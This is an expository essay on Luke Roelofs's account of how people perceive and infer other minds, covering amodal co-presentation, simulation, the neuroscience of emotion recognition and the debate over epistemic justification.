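# Luke Roelofs on perceiving and inferring other minds

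## Do we see what others feel, or work it out?

Luke Roelofs is a philosopher at the University of Texas at Arlington who works on consciousness, including how one person can know about another's. In *Amodal Mind-Perception*, a paper for the 2015 online conference Minds Online, Roelofs proposed that people perceive one another's minds in much the way they perceive the unseen back of a cup. Roelofs (2017) developed the proposal into a full theory in *Seeing the Invisible*, which the journal *Erkenntnis* published online in February 2017 and in print in 2018. There Roelofs went further than in the conference paper, arguing that perceiving a mind in this way also involves inferring it.

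The background is the old problem of other minds. Suppose a friend comes into the kitchen with a furrowed brow and narrowed eyes and puts the shopping down harder than necessary. You know at once that your friend is angry. The puzzle is how you know, since anyone can see the brow and the shopping, but the anger seems to be something only your friend feels.

Anita Avramides, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, distinguishes a "thin" doubt from a "thick" one. The thin doubt is the everyday one that you have misread your friend, who may only be tired. The thick doubt is that your friend might be an automaton who feels nothing. Someone troubled by neither can still ask where the knowledge comes from, which is the question that matters most for Roelofs. You usually know that you are angry without consulting evidence, but you have to judge what your friend feels by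 what your friend does and says. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer argued that no change of position could remove this difference. A person born earlier might have witnessed an event that you can only read about, but "it is not an accident that one is not someone else". Ayer thought telepathy would not help either, because if your friend's feeling turned up in your mind, it would be your feeling.

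### Working it out

The traditional answer, which Roelofs calls inferentialism, is that we work out what others feel by reasoning. Its defenders hold that knowledge of other minds takes a distinct step beyond perception, in which we apply to what we sense some principle that we also use to reason about things without minds. René Descartes gave the classic illustration in his *Meditations* of 1641. He wrote that he would normally say he sees men, but that he actually sees only hats and cloaks, which might conceal automatons, and judges that there are men underneath.

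Two centuries later John Stuart Mill tried to spell the judgement out with the argument from analogy. He noticed a regular sequence in himself, in which something affects his body, he has a feeling, and some outward behaviour follows. In other people he could observe only the first and last steps. Since these matched his own, he concluded that other people had the middle step too, and that their feelings were the same sort of thing as his. So if being kept waiting makes you angry, and your anger makes you frown, then a friend who has been kept waiting and is frowning is presumably angry as well.

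The argument has been criticised because it generalises to everybody from a single case and because nobody can check its conclusion. Norman Malcolm, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, objected even to its starting point, that people learn what a feeling is by attending to their own. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson defended the argument in 1972, replying that a conclusion nobody can verify is also one that nobody can refute, and that one's own case may be enough to establish a link between feelings and behaviour. Roelofs thinks the complaints about the strength of the inference can be met, but sets them aside because they concern whether the inference is a good one, and Roelofs wants to know whether people's ordinary relation to each other involves an inference at all.

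Other inferentialists prefer an inference to the best explanation. They hold that you believe in your friend's anger for the same kind of reason that physicists believe in electrons. It explains what you observe better than the alternatives do. Robert Pargetter defended this approach in 1984 and considered several alternatives, including that God is working other people like puppets. He thought the approach had the advantage that it can support belief in the minds of beings that behave quite unlike oneself, including members of other species. Andrew Melnyk replied that gross behaviour is not enough evidence unless one adds what one knows from one's own case, which brings back part of the analogy.

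Roelofs gives Bertrand Russell as the example of a philosopher who argued from the best explanation, but this describes only part of Russell's view. In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell (1959) traced the belief in other minds partly to analogy and partly to a more general habit of looking for common causes. If two copies of a book agree word for word, you conclude that they have a common source, and you can trace it back through the publisher to an author, who surely had thoughts while writing it. This does look like an argument from the best explanation. But Russell also proposed a "postulate of analogy", mainly to justify belief in other minds. If, whenever we can observe both A and B, we have reason to think that A causes B, then A probably also occurred in cases where we observe B but cannot check for A. If A is anger and B is a frown, this is close to Mill's argument.

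More recent debate has been about the mechanism. According to theory theory, people acquire a "folk psychology", a working theory of how beliefs, desires and feelings produce behaviour, much as they learn to predict machines or fluids. According to simulation theory, they use their own minds as a model. They put themselves in the other person's place, often without trying or noticing, and attribute the resulting mental state to that person. Roelofs calls both theories "broadly continuous" with inferentialism because both describe a two-step process, in which you first perceive a frown and then attribute anger through a different kind of process, either applying a theory or running a simulation.

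Identifying the mechanism does not settle whether the result is perception or inference. If you recognize your friend's anger by imagining being your friend, it is still unclear why the imagining should tell you anything about your friend's actual state, and whether it could be part of seeing. The German philosopher Theodor Lipps had already combined the two ideas in 1907. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, he held that a person who looks at an angry face instinctively tends to imitate both the expression and the anger. Because the person is unaware of doing so, the anger seems to be in the face.

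### Just seeing it

Perceptualism is the view that we can sometimes perceive what others feel or think. Wittgenstein wrote that we describe a face immediately as sad or bored, often when we could not describe its features in any other terms, rather than seeing it contort and then inferring joy or grief. He said of another person's fear, "I do not surmise fear in him – I see it". Perceptualists need not claim that this always happens. When a friend does something out of character, you may have to work out the reasons, and you notice that this is different from seeing what someone feels.

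Among living philosophers, Shaun Gallagher has argued hardest that we perceive other minds directly. He objects to both theory theory and simulation theory because they treat other people's mental states as inaccessible, so that an observer has to reach them through behaviour. On his own "interaction theory", people perceive each other's actions and expressions as already meaningful. Overgaard (2017), in *The Unobservability Thesis*, contrasts Gallagher's claim that there is "no inference to make" with the psychologist Alan Leslie's statement that the mental states of others are completely hidden from the senses and so "can only ever be inferred". Both tie the need for inference to whether minds are hidden, which leaves little room for Roelofs's conclusion that a mind can be hidden and perceived at the same time.

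Perceptualism is easiest to hold for behaviourists, who think that having a mental state is just behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. If anger is a way of behaving, seeing it is no more mysterious than seeing someone limp. Most recent perceptualists are not behaviourists, though, and some make only a modest claim. The American philosopher Fred Dretske held that you can see that a friend is angry without seeing the anger, as you can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat. Avramides explains that Dretske required that the friend would not look angry to you in those conditions without being angry.

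The main support for perceptualism comes from experience, since other people do not seem to us like hypotheses. Someone asked how they knew that a friend was angry may only manage "they just seemed angry." Roelofs notes that people are bad at naming the cues they rely on and may even reject a correct list of them. Taken alone, this is not very strong evidence, because many inferences are also quick and habitual, such as believing that somebody is at the door when you hear the doorbell. Jessie Munton, in her commentary on Roelofs's conference paper, also pointed out that how people first learn that others have feelings is a separate question from how an adult reads a familiar face so easily. Something like Mill's argument could be the right answer to the first question even if nobody goes through it in everyday life.

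Illusions make a better argument that we see what others feel. Suppose your friend is furious about some news but pretends to be delighted, not knowing that you have found out the truth. Roelofs observes that if the performance is good enough, you cannot help experiencing your friend as happy, even while you remind yourself that it is an act. An ordinary conclusion goes away when you learn it is false. For example, you stop thinking that someone is at the door once you learn that the doorbell you heard was a recording. The happy face is more like the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which still look unequal after you have measured them. Roelofs adds findings from vision science, which suggest that early visual areas of the brain handle awareness of at least some mental states, such as the intention behind a movement. Roelofs presents these points as a challenge that inferentialists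 have to meet, not as a refutation, which seems right. Your friend's look of happiness cannot simply be a belief of yours, since you believe the opposite. But inference may still have helped produce that look, and you may not be entitled to trust it.

Perceptualists have their own difficulty, which is explaining the privacy of feelings. Anyone in the kitchen can see the colour of your friend's hair, and your friend has no special access to it. If anger were visible in the same way, you could in principle know about your friend's anger just as your friend does. But however well you read the face, only your friend feels the anger, even when your friend is perfectly open and free of self-deception. A perceptualist might reply that you are both directly aware of the anger, and differ only in that your friend cannot be mistaken about it. Roelofs considered this reply in the conference paper and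 found it implausible, because infallibility, unless very heavily qualified, is a poor account of what is special about knowing one's own mind. Inferentialists have no trouble with privacy, since they would expect you to need a second step to get from the public frown to the private anger.

### Three disputes under one name

Some of the deadlock is verbal. Overgaard shows how much depends on the meaning of "inference". Nobody denies that we infer other people's mental states if any cognitive processing counts as inference, but hardly anybody thinks we always do so by conscious reasoning. In 2015 Joel Smith, a philosopher who had defended a similar view of mind-perception (becoming aware of someone's mental state by looking or listening), asked Roelofs which kinds of inferentialism and perceptualism they meant. In the *Erkenntnis* article, Roelofs answers by separating three disagreements.

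One question is phenomenological, meaning that it concerns what experience contains. When you look at your angry friend, is the anger part of how things appear to you, or do you experience only a face and add the anger in thought? Roelofs prefers to word the perceptual answer as seeing your friend *as* angry, rather than seeing your friend's anger. Roelofs says the importance of this distinction wasn't clear to them until Smith raised it.

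The psychological disagreement is about the process that makes you aware of someone's anger. Roelofs counts a process as perceptual if it brings information from the surroundings into the mind with considerable independence from what the person already believes. Roelofs counts it as inferential if it follows rational principles and the person has at least some access to it and control over it. These definitions allow a process to be both perceptual and inferential.

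Finally, there is an epistemological disagreement about what justifies you in believing that your friend is angry. On the perceptual view, it is enough that your experience presents your friend as angry. On the inferential view, your justification also depends on having good evidence and reasoning soundly from it.

Roelofs treats our awareness of what others feel as perceptual in some respects and inferential in others. Philosophers who speak simply of "perception" or "inference" tend to assume that whatever belongs to the content of experience must also have a perceptual origin and need no further support.

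| Dispute | Question | Roelofs's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenological | Is the anger part of what you experience? | Perceptual |
| Psychological | What kind of process makes you aware of it? | Both perceptual and inferential |
| Epistemological | What justifies your belief in it? | Inferential |

The entry in the middle row reflects a change of mind. In the conference paper, Roelofs thought it misleading to describe this kind of awareness as inferring what is hidden from what is visible, and said it did not really matter whether the view was called perceptualist, inferentialist, both or neither. By 2017 they were arguing for "both". They argued that we perceive other people's mental states as present but hidden, through what Roelofs calls co-presentation, and that in doing so we also infer them, which is why the resulting beliefs still need good evidence.

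## How behaviour can make a hidden feeling present

Seeing a cup from the front is a simple example of co-presentation. In a narrow sense, you see only the side facing you, since no light from the far side reaches your eyes. In a broader sense, you see the whole cup, and you are aware of its back as something you are not seeing. Roelofs explains that you see the front *as* the front of something that also has a back. The front is the cup's revealed aspect, and the back is its concealed aspect. The idea goes back to the German philosopher Edmund Husserl, and psychologists call it amodal perception.

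The cup also hides part of the table under it, but you see one unbroken surface that continues behind the cup, not a brown surface with a cup-shaped hole in it. Here the revealed and concealed aspects are two parts of a single surface, but they can also be in the same place. A house in fog looks like an ordinary house with plenty of detail that you cannot make out, rather than a blurry house. Its rough outline is revealed and its detail is concealed. Touch works in the same way. If you hold a cup by the handle in the dark, you feel it as the handle of a cup.

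Nanay (2009), in *Perception and imagination*, defines amodal perception as perceiving the parts of a perceived object from which we receive no sensory stimulation. Almost everything we see involves some amodal perception by this definition, with soap bubbles and transparent glass cubes as possible exceptions. How much you are aware of on an object's hidden side depends partly on what you know. You may seem to see your own cup as having the same pattern all the way round, while a stranger's cup just seems to have a back of some colour.

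In all these cases we perceive something as unperceived. Roelofs suggests that we can also perceive something as *imperceptible*. When your angry friend faces you, you cannot see their back, but you could walk round and look at it. You could not see the anger from any position, but Roelofs proposes that you are aware of it too, because you experience the narrowed eyes as continuous with a feeling. If so, the privacy of feelings is no longer a reason to deny that we perceive them, since the anger appears to you as something hidden.

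### What are a frown and a feeling both part of?

A theory of this kind has to specify what is revealed, what is concealed, and what whole they both belong to. This is easy for the cup but hard for your friend's anger, which is neither another surface of the frown nor a fine detail you could make out by coming closer. Joel Smith, in *Seeing Other People* (2010), and Joel Krueger, in *Seeing mind in action* (2011), had already suggested what the whole might be. Krueger rejects co-presentation, but Roelofs thinks Krueger's view of the mind suggests a version of it.

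| | Revealed | Concealed | The whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | What the person does | What else the person is disposed to do | The mental state |
| Version suggested by Krueger | Behaviour that is part of the mental state | The rest of the mental state | The mental state |
| Roelofs | Behaviour | The mental state | A process containing both |

Smith starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. Being miserable might involve dispositions to frown, to cry if somebody is kind, and to turn down invitations. When you see a miserable person frown, you see one of these dispositions at work and anticipate how the person would behave in other circumstances.

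Smith takes from Husserl the idea that anticipations like these are part of perception itself. Part of seeing a book as solid is anticipating that more of it would come into view if you moved your head. Smith proposes that you perceive someone as miserable if the anticipations in your perception of them match the role that defines misery. The match can be incomplete, so you might see that someone is miserable without seeing whether the misery is tolerable or abject. For Smith, then, the misery corresponds to the whole book rather than to its back, because the frown presents part of the misery and your anticipations co-present the rest.

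Krueger doubts that anyone can see a disposition. You can see that a lump of sugar is soluble by watching it dissolve, but you do not see its solubility. Roelofs worries instead that Smith's account works only for one form of functionalism. According to role-state functionalism, being miserable is having some state or other that plays the misery role. According to realiser-state functionalism, misery is whatever state plays that role, such as a pattern of brain activity. The difference is like that between the office of prime minister and the person who holds it. Appointing ministers is part of what defines the office, but it is only something the person does.

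If role-state functionalists are right, the dispositions make up the misery, and a frown reveals part of it. Roelofs says they would happily accept Smith's account if they held this view. But if misery is the state that plays the role, or if functionalism is false, the frown and the behaviour you anticipate are only effects of the misery, not parts of it. Smith's account also fits poorly with the privacy of feelings. It treats the concealed part of your friend's anger as things your friend would do, which other people could see in the right circumstances, whereas what seemed private was how the anger feels.

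Krueger objects that co-presentation leaves minds "a half-step removed from direct perceptual reach", since strictly we see only behaviour. Krueger argues instead that some behaviour is literally part of some mental states, so when we see the behaviour, we see part of the mind. In a later handbook chapter, *Direct Social Perception*, Krueger describes emotions as "concretely embodied in behavior" and not hidden behind it. In support, Krueger cites evidence that smiling contributes to the experience of happiness, that gesturing makes mathematical and scientific reasoning more efficient, and that practising a dance move helps people think about it.

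Roelofs replies that this evidence shows only that behaviour affects mental states, which it could do without being part of them. Moving your arms might send signals back to areas of the brain that other areas cannot activate directly, but that would not mean your arm muscles were thinking. If everything that helped someone think were part of their mind, a mathematician's calculator would be part of the mathematician's mind. Krueger accepts that such tools sometimes are part of the mind, a position known as the extended mind thesis, but hoped to defend the claim about bodies without relying on it. Roelofs thinks this cannot be done, because there is little more reason to count gestures as parts of thinking than to count calculators.

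Roelofs also gives an example that should trouble even people who accept the extended mind thesis. Someone carrying a plate sees something shocking and drops it. You can see the person's shock in this behaviour, but letting go of a plate is surely not part of feeling shocked, and it does not help the person take in what they have seen. The example shows that we can see a mental state in behaviour that is not part of it, so Krueger's view cannot be the whole explanation. It does not refute Krueger, who claims only that *some* expressive behaviour is part of the mind.

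### Roelofs's answer: a process with two parts

Roelofs accepts Krueger's point that a feeling and its expression are often so closely connected that they work as a unit, but denies that the unit is the feeling. They call the unit a psychocorporeal process, meaning a process with a mental part and a bodily part. Your friend's happiness and your friend's smile cause and reinforce each other. Neither is part of the other, but both are parts of the process, just as the front and the back are parts of a cup. When you see the smile, you see the process, and you experience the happiness as its concealed part. Roelofs calls this the Causal Co-Presentation view. It does not require a feeling to consist of behaviour, or even to be physical, so people with very different theories of the mind could accept it.

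The view mainly concerns what Roelofs calls direct expression, in which a mental state shows itself in behaviour without any further decision, calculation, pretence or effort. A face can directly express an emotion, an attempt to act can directly express an intention, and the way someone turns towards a thing can directly express attention. Words sometimes directly express a thought. But if your angry friend calmly decides to send a letter of complaint, the letter results from the anger without directly expressing it.

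The connection can also run from the body to the mind. Roelofs calls this direct impression. If you see a ball hit someone in the stomach, you may wince before the person has had time to react, because you see the blow as painful. The blow co-presents the pain as its effect. Similarly, if you see someone in good light with their eyes open and pointed at a clock, you are aware of them as seeing the clock.

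Ordinary language has many descriptions of the processes that Roelofs says we see all day long, but it has no general noun for them, so Roelofs invented one. "Walking cheerfully" normally means feeling cheerful and showing it in the way one walks. "She raised her arm" normally means that her arm went up because she intended it to, and we have to add "unintentionally" if we mean something else. Roelofs wanted a term with a fixed meaning because some of these phrases can also describe the mental state or the behaviour alone. The examples show that we often talk about feeling and behaviour together. They are weaker evidence that we *perceive* them together, since people also describe a bruise as painful without settling how they know that it hurts.

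Roelofs therefore looks for cases that don't involve minds. Watching part of a race can make you aware of the whole race, but the parts you don't see happen earlier or later, whereas pain and a grimace usually happen at the same time. A better case is a pot of water bubbling over a hidden fire. Roelofs suggests that you can see the fire heating the water, because you see the bubbling as one stage of a familiar process and experience the fire as present now.

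Roelofs says the closest comparison is with someone running behind a low wall. You see only the top half of the runner, but the arms and trunk move in such close coordination with the legs that it is natural to say you see the person running.

The runner is a convincing case of co-presentation, but the legs and trunk belong to one body, so the ordinary perception of a partly covered object may explain much of it. The fire and the water are a better test of Roelofs's idea because they are separate things connected only by cause and effect. But it is less obvious that you perceive the fire rather than just know that something must be heating the water.

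### A hidden side that nobody can check

Husserl himself saw a problem with comparing minds to the backs of objects. If you doubt that a book has a back, you can turn it over and look. But as Smith puts the objection, no better view of a frown would bring the misery itself into sight. If co-presenting something involves anticipating how it would look from another angle, it seems that a mind could never be co-presented.

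Smith follows Husserl and replies that we can check indirectly. If your friend is angry, their later behaviour should fit with anger, and if it doesn't, you will notice the mismatch. People often discover that they have misread someone in this way. But they are checking more behaviour, so the reply suits Smith's view, on which the concealed part consists of dispositions to behave, better than Roelofs's.

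Roelofs replies that co-presentation does not require checking to be really possible. In a drawing of a horse standing behind a wall, you see the horse as continuing behind the wall, although there is only paper there and nobody could look behind the wall to check. Nanay discusses a drawing in which a block covers the middle of what should be two horses. You can see from the other horses in the picture how long a horse should be, but you cannot help seeing one extremely long horse. Smith had also used a picture of a circle partly covered by a square to show that we can experience something as having a hidden part while knowing that it has none.

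According to Roelofs, for something hidden to be present to you, you only need some idea of what checking for it would involve. For the drawing, you would have to look behind the wall. For your friend's anger, you would have to be your friend and feel the anger yourself. Both are equally impossible.

This answers Husserl's version of the objection, but a related problem remains. We know what looking behind a drawn wall would be like because we have looked behind real ones. Munton, commenting on Roelofs's conference paper, asked how anyone could learn that a mountain has another side if they could never walk over it. Roelofs can reply that everyone has been on the far side of one such mountain, because everyone has felt anger. That explains where the idea of a hidden feeling comes from, but it brings back the old question of how we can learn about other people's feelings from our own.

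### Why not the bite as well as the bone?

One of Roelofs's own examples can be used to object to their view. A palaeontologist glances at a fossil bone and sees at once that a predator damaged it millions of years ago. This takes no more effort than seeing that a friend is angry. But Roelofs denies that the palaeontologist perceives the bite, because the bite does not seem to be happening here and now. Roelofs uses the case to show that a causal link is not enough for co-presentation, and that the cause and effect must also be aspects of one thing.

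For Roelofs, anger and a frown are also cause and effect. They are aspects of one thing only because they belong to the same process, but the bite and the damaged bone could equally be said to belong to one long process of fossil-making. Roelofs therefore needs to explain why some processes are more unified than others, and points to the strength and density of the causal connections, feedback in both directions, and the difficulty of saying where one part stops and another starts. The fossil case has none of these features. The predator bit the bone once, and nothing that happened to the bone afterwards affected the bite.

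Other examples fall in between. Water has little effect on the fire that heats it. The falling plate does nothing to produce the shock, although Roelofs treats it as a case in which we see someone's shock. Feedback therefore cannot be essential, and Roelofs says only that it is often present. Timing alone is not enough. A thermometer responds continuously to the temperature of a room, but Herschbach (2015), in *Direct Social Perception and Dual Process Theories of Mindreading*, points out that on the usual account of direct perception we perceive only the thermometer and take it as a sign of the temperature.

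Smith gives a harder case in *The phenomenology of face-to-face mindreading*, a 2015 article that no longer relies on dispositions. A poker player scratches her chin in a distinctive way when, and only when, she is excited during a game. An opponent who knows this can tell that she is excited, but Smith thinks she does not *look* excited in the way that a beaming person looks happy. Yet the scratching is as reliable as any smile, and if she does it without deciding to, it seems to meet Roelofs's definition of direct expression.

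Smith says that someone looks happy if most people who look that way do so because they are happy. Scratching your chin doesn't make you look excited, because most people who do it are not excited. On this account, the difference depends on what is common in a population rather than on how closely feeling and behaviour are connected in one person. Smith acknowledges that some psychologists doubt whether emotions typically cause the facial expressions we associate with them. If they are right, Roelofs's theory has a problem too, because many smiles and frowns would not belong to the tightly connected processes it describes.

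Roelofs could answer that someone who had played against her for years might come to see excitement in the scratching. That seems plausible, but it suggests that the bone and the frown differ only in degree. Roelofs's wording suggests this too, since they say that the causal connection is strong and reciprocal "enough" for us to perceive the whole process in either part. Herschbach notes that defenders of direct perception usually apply it to intentions and emotions because these are more closely tied to particular behaviour than beliefs are, which is also a difference of degree.

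A difference of degree in the causal connection could still produce a sharp difference in experience, just as water gets steadily hotter and then boils. But the connection can't do this by itself, because your furious friend's pretended delight still looks like happiness even though no happiness is connected to the smile. You must be treating the smile as one side of a familiar process, and Roelofs thinks you do this through mental imagery, which the mind generates and binds to what the senses provide. The close connection between real happiness and real smiles would then explain why you are usually right when you see happiness in a smile.

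## What imagination adds, and why the belief still needs evidence

If a friend beams at news you know they hate, they can still look happy to you even though they are furious. To explain this, Roelofs starts from Bence Nanay's account of how we perceive the hidden parts of ordinary objects.

Nanay asks how you represent a cat's tail when one picket of a fence covers it. The tail sends no light to your eyes, so Nanay thinks you don't strictly see it, and that your brain supplies mental imagery of it instead. In a later book, Nanay defined such imagery as "perceptual representation that is not directly triggered by sensory input" (quoted in Calzavarini 2025, *Commentary on Bence Nanay, Mental Imagery*). The imagery arises by itself and places the tail behind the picket, at a certain distance from you, whereas picturing an apple with your eyes closed takes effort and usually doesn't place the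 apple anywhere in the room. Roelofs suggests that the brain binds the imagery of the tail to the visible parts of the cat in much the way it binds a colour to a shape, so you experience one whole cat.

Nanay gives two reasons to doubt that you see part of the cat and simply believe in the rest. The first is his drawing of the impossibly long horse. You know how long horses are, and a belief inferred from that knowledge could hardly ignore it. The second is the Kanizsa triangle, in which three discs with wedges cut out of them make you see a triangle whose sides nobody has drawn. Cells in the primary visual cortex, where the cortex begins to process what we see, respond to the missing sides, although cells in the retina do not. Nanay argues that a belief could not have produced this activity. This is only indirect evidence about the cat, because the triangle seems to lie in front of the discs,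 whereas the cat's tail is behind the fence. Nanay relies on research suggesting that the same early mechanisms handle both cases.

Roelofs adds the example of a stage set, which still looks like a building even when you know it is flat. In the same way, your friend still looks delighted even when you believe they are not.

The philosopher Alva Noë has proposed instead that the tail is present to you because you could bring it into view by moving. Nanay objects that you could also walk into the next room and see a cat there, yet you don't now perceive that cat. Besides, no movement would uncover the hidden part of a drawing. Roelofs points out that Noë's proposal is absurd when applied to feelings, since you would perceive your friend's delight only if you could do something to turn into your friend.

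Imagery fits these cases better because beliefs can influence it without fully determining it. Someone who had never seen a house would not see the stage set as having rooms behind it, and someone who knows the set well may learn to see it as flat. You can see an actor as a heartbroken lover, then as a person earning a living, and then as the lover again. With some effort, you might see your friend's smile as a mask.

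Nanay's account has critics. Robert Briscoe (2011), in *Mental Imagery and the Varieties of Amodal Perception*, argues that we represent hidden features sometimes with imagery, but sometimes with strictly visual representations or with beliefs. Cavedon-Taylor, in *Mental Imagery*, denies that imagery is a kind of perceptual state at all, partly because this would turn disorders of imagery into disorders of perception. Roelofs can probably accept the second criticism. They call co-presentation perceptual because the hidden thing seems to be right there, and can still seem so when you believe otherwise. Imagery could help to produce that experience even if it is not perceptual when it occurs alone. Briscoe's criticism matters more, because we might represent feelings by belief, and Roelofs's best evidence against this is the faked smile.

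### From pictures to feelings

Roelofs replaces sensory imagery with simulation, because a mental picture can show the back of a cup but not what it is like to be happy. When you recognise a pattern in your friend's behaviour, such as a broad smile and a raised voice, it triggers a simulation of the feeling that normally goes with it. Your brain then binds the simulated happiness to the smile, so you experience your friend's happy smiling as a single psychocorporeal process. All of this is automatic, so a good enough performance triggers it just as real happiness would, and what you know about the news doesn't stop it.

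Gallagher regards simulation theory as a rival to perceptualism, but Roelofs replies that the simulation is so closely bound to what you see that it is part of the perception.

It is less clear what it means to project a feeling into space. Imagery can copy the shape and location of the back of a cup, but happiness has no shape. When Roelofs sketched this idea in 2015, they admitted passing over puzzling differences between sensory and sympathetic imagination. The later article gives both kinds the same role without explaining these differences. Perhaps the simulated happiness only has to attach to the smile, which has a location. But something must also mark the happiness as your friend's, or you would just feel happier yourself.

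### Do you need a feeling to recognise it?

Roelofs cites several kinds of evidence for simulation. People tend to act as if others share their beliefs, even when they have evidence to the contrary, and thinking about others uses some of the same brain systems as thinking about oneself. The evidence most relevant to seeing feelings is that people who have trouble feeling an emotion also have trouble recognising it in others. For this, Roelofs cites a study of brain damage and a study of a drug.

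In the first, published in 1994, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues examined a patient known as S.M., who had lost the amygdala on both sides of the brain to a rare disease. The amygdala is a small structure deep in each hemisphere that is involved in emotion. S.M. could recognise people from their faces but had difficulty recognising fear, or several emotions in a single face. According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, S.M. could draw happy, sad, angry and disgusted faces but not a frightened one. A follow-up, *Fear and the human amygdala* (1995), found that damage to the amygdala on only one side did not impair the recognition of fear.

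In the second study, *Selective disruption of the recognition of facial expressions of anger* (2002), Lawrence, Calder and colleagues gave healthy men a single dose of sulpiride, which blocks one class of dopamine receptors. They chose it because dopamine seems to help several species process signals of aggression. The men became worse at recognising angry faces, but not at recognising other emotions or matching photographs of strangers, so the drug had not simply impaired their perception of faces in general. The result supports simulation only if the drug also weakened the men's capacity for anger, which a test of recognition can't show.

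Later research has made the case of S.M. harder to interpret. *Recognition of facial emotion in nine individuals with bilateral amygdala damage* (1999) compared nine people who had damage to both amygdalas with a control group. As a group, the nine were worse at recognising fear, but their individual scores ranged from severely impaired to essentially normal, and none of them had trouble with happy faces.

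Adolphs and colleagues later traced S.M.'s difficulty to a failure to use information from other people's eyes. If that is right, S.M. may have been missing the visual cue rather than failing to simulate the fear. Someone who couldn't simulate fear should also have trouble recognizing it in voices. *Unimpaired discrimination of fearful prosody after amygdala lesion* describes two other patients with damage confined to the amygdala. One told frightened voices from neutral ones as well as healthy people did, and the other did better.

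Some evidence suggests that people with amygdala damage also feel less fear, as the argument for simulation requires. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* lists a weaker experience of fear among the problems that amygdala damage shares with psychopathy. But later research has also complicated the drug finding. Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Involved in Recognizing Emotions* describes an experiment in which healthy people took haloperidol, another dopamine blocker, on one day and a placebo on another, and then judged emotions from how people moved. The drug's effect depended on how much dopamine the participants seemed to have to begin with.

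Disgust provides better evidence. Bastiaansen, Thioux and Keysers (2009), in *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, describe an experiment in which the same area in and around the front of the insula became active both when people smelled something unpleasant and when they watched an actor look disgusted. Two patients with damage to this area could not feel disgust and had trouble recognising it. But Bastiaansen and colleagues found no reliable match in general between particular emotions and brain regions.

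Even if feeling an emotion were reliably linked to recognising it in others, we still wouldn't know what the feeling contributes. People who suffer amygdala damage later in life usually recognise fear normally, which led some researchers to suggest that the amygdala is needed to learn about fear but not to use that knowledge. Similarly, you might have needed your own happiness to learn what smiles mean, but not need to simulate it every time you see one. The research makes it plausible that simulation is involved in reading faces, but it doesn't show that simulation is what makes your friend look happy when you know they aren't.

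### Why Roelofs also calls this inference

Roelofs thinks that when your friend beams at you, you infer that they are happy, even though you don't consciously reason from the smile. Smiles are usually good evidence of happiness, so your mind is following a sound principle. But that alone doesn't make the inference yours, because much of what the brain does follows sound principles without being anything *you* do. For example, your auditory system locates a sound by comparing what reaches your two ears, but you just hear the sound as coming from the left, without any access to the comparison.

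With the smile, you are aware of the evidence as well as the conclusion, and you have some idea of how they are connected. If someone asks why your friend looks happy, you may first say it is something about the face, then, after more thought, mention the eyes or the voice. Roelofs says you are spelling out what you had already grasped. You also have some control over the result. You can try to see the delight as false, even if you don't succeed, whereas you can't even try to hear a sound from the left as coming from the right.

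In the conference paper, Roelofs gave two reasons against calling this inference. The first is that the process is too quick and unconscious to be something the person does. The second is that the conclusion changes how the evidence looks, since a smile looks different once you see it as happy. The argument from access and control answers the first. On the second, Roelofs says only, in the *Erkenntnis* article, that the hidden side depends largely on the visible one, and not the other way round.

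In *Other Minds Are Neither Seen Nor Inferred*, the philosopher Mason Westfall gives evidence that people often misidentify the cues they use to recognize emotions. Many are surprised to learn that the eyes alone are enough to identify most expressions. In one experiment, people could not tell extreme joy from extreme distress from the face alone, and the same face looked positive on one body and negative on another. Yet a viewer who was asked why the person looked joyful might still point to the face.

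Roelofs claims only that our access is imperfect, so they can accept such mistakes. But they need your answer to reveal what really guided you, and someone making up a plausible explanation could also become more specific when pressed. Roelofs also uses our difficulty in naming these cues to suggest that we perceive feelings, and our ability to name some of the cues to show that we infer feelings. These claims are compatible if we have partial access, but then neither the difficulty nor the ability is strong evidence by itself. The argument from control is not much stronger. You can switch between seeing a duck and a rabbit in the ambiguous duck-rabbit drawing, and it is not obvious that you are inferring either of them.

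### Spikes under the table

The other part of Roelofs's inferentialism concerns what you are entitled to believe. If a wall looks blue to you, Roelofs thinks this alone justifies you in believing it is blue. You could lose that justification by learning that the lighting is strange, but you don't first need evidence that the lighting is normal. But Roelofs thinks beliefs about hidden things are justified only if what you can see supports them.

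Suppose a table just seems to you to have spikes on its underside. Nothing about the visible parts suggests spikes, but the impression persists. Roelofs says you should not believe it. You aren't to blame for the experience, any more than for seeing an optical illusion, but you would be wrong to trust it. If you look for your evidence of the spikes, you will find none.

Roelofs points out that prejudice about someone's gender or ethnic group can make a neutral face look hostile, and wishful thinking can make an uncomfortable person look happy. In Roelofs's view, the prejudiced observer is not justified, even at first, in believing that the person is hostile, because a neutral face is not evidence of hostility. If an experience were always enough to justify a belief, the observer would be justified, at least until contrary evidence turned up.

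Your friend's smile is different. If you hadn't known about the news, you would have been justified in believing that your friend was happy, since a convincing smile is good evidence, but the belief would have been false. Now that you know the truth, the smile is no longer enough to justify that belief. Someone who thinks that experience justifies beliefs directly can say the same, so the faked smile doesn't decide between the two views.

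The spikes example is meant to decide between them, because the problem there is that the belief lacks support, not that there is evidence against it. But you probably do have evidence against it, since you know that tables hardly ever have spikes underneath. An opponent could say that the experience gives you some justification, which this knowledge cancels. To rule that out, we would have to imagine someone with no idea what the underside of a table is usually like, and it is hard to be sure what that person ought to believe.

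The prejudiced observer is also less likely than you to discover the mistake. You can realize on reflection that nothing supports the spikes, but an observer who already sees hostility may look at the face again and find "evidence" in the set of the mouth. Roelofs's condition explains what is wrong with the belief, but the person who holds it may not be able to tell.

### Taking experience at face value

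Joel Smith rejected this part of the view in his comments on Roelofs's conference paper. He argued that if your friend looks happy to you, you only have to take your experience at face value to believe that your friend is happy, which is not an inference. Roelofs answered with the example of a chair that seems to have spikes on its far side, which is similar to the table example.

Smith then compared perception with testimony. Suppose a colleague tells you that a shop is closed and you believe it. You may need a reason to think your colleague is reliable, or it may be enough that they are. Either way, your belief doesn't count as inferential just because your colleague inferred that the shop was closed. Smith likewise saw no reason for it to matter that an inference produced your experience, unless experiences themselves can be justified or unjustified, which he called "a pretty wild claim".

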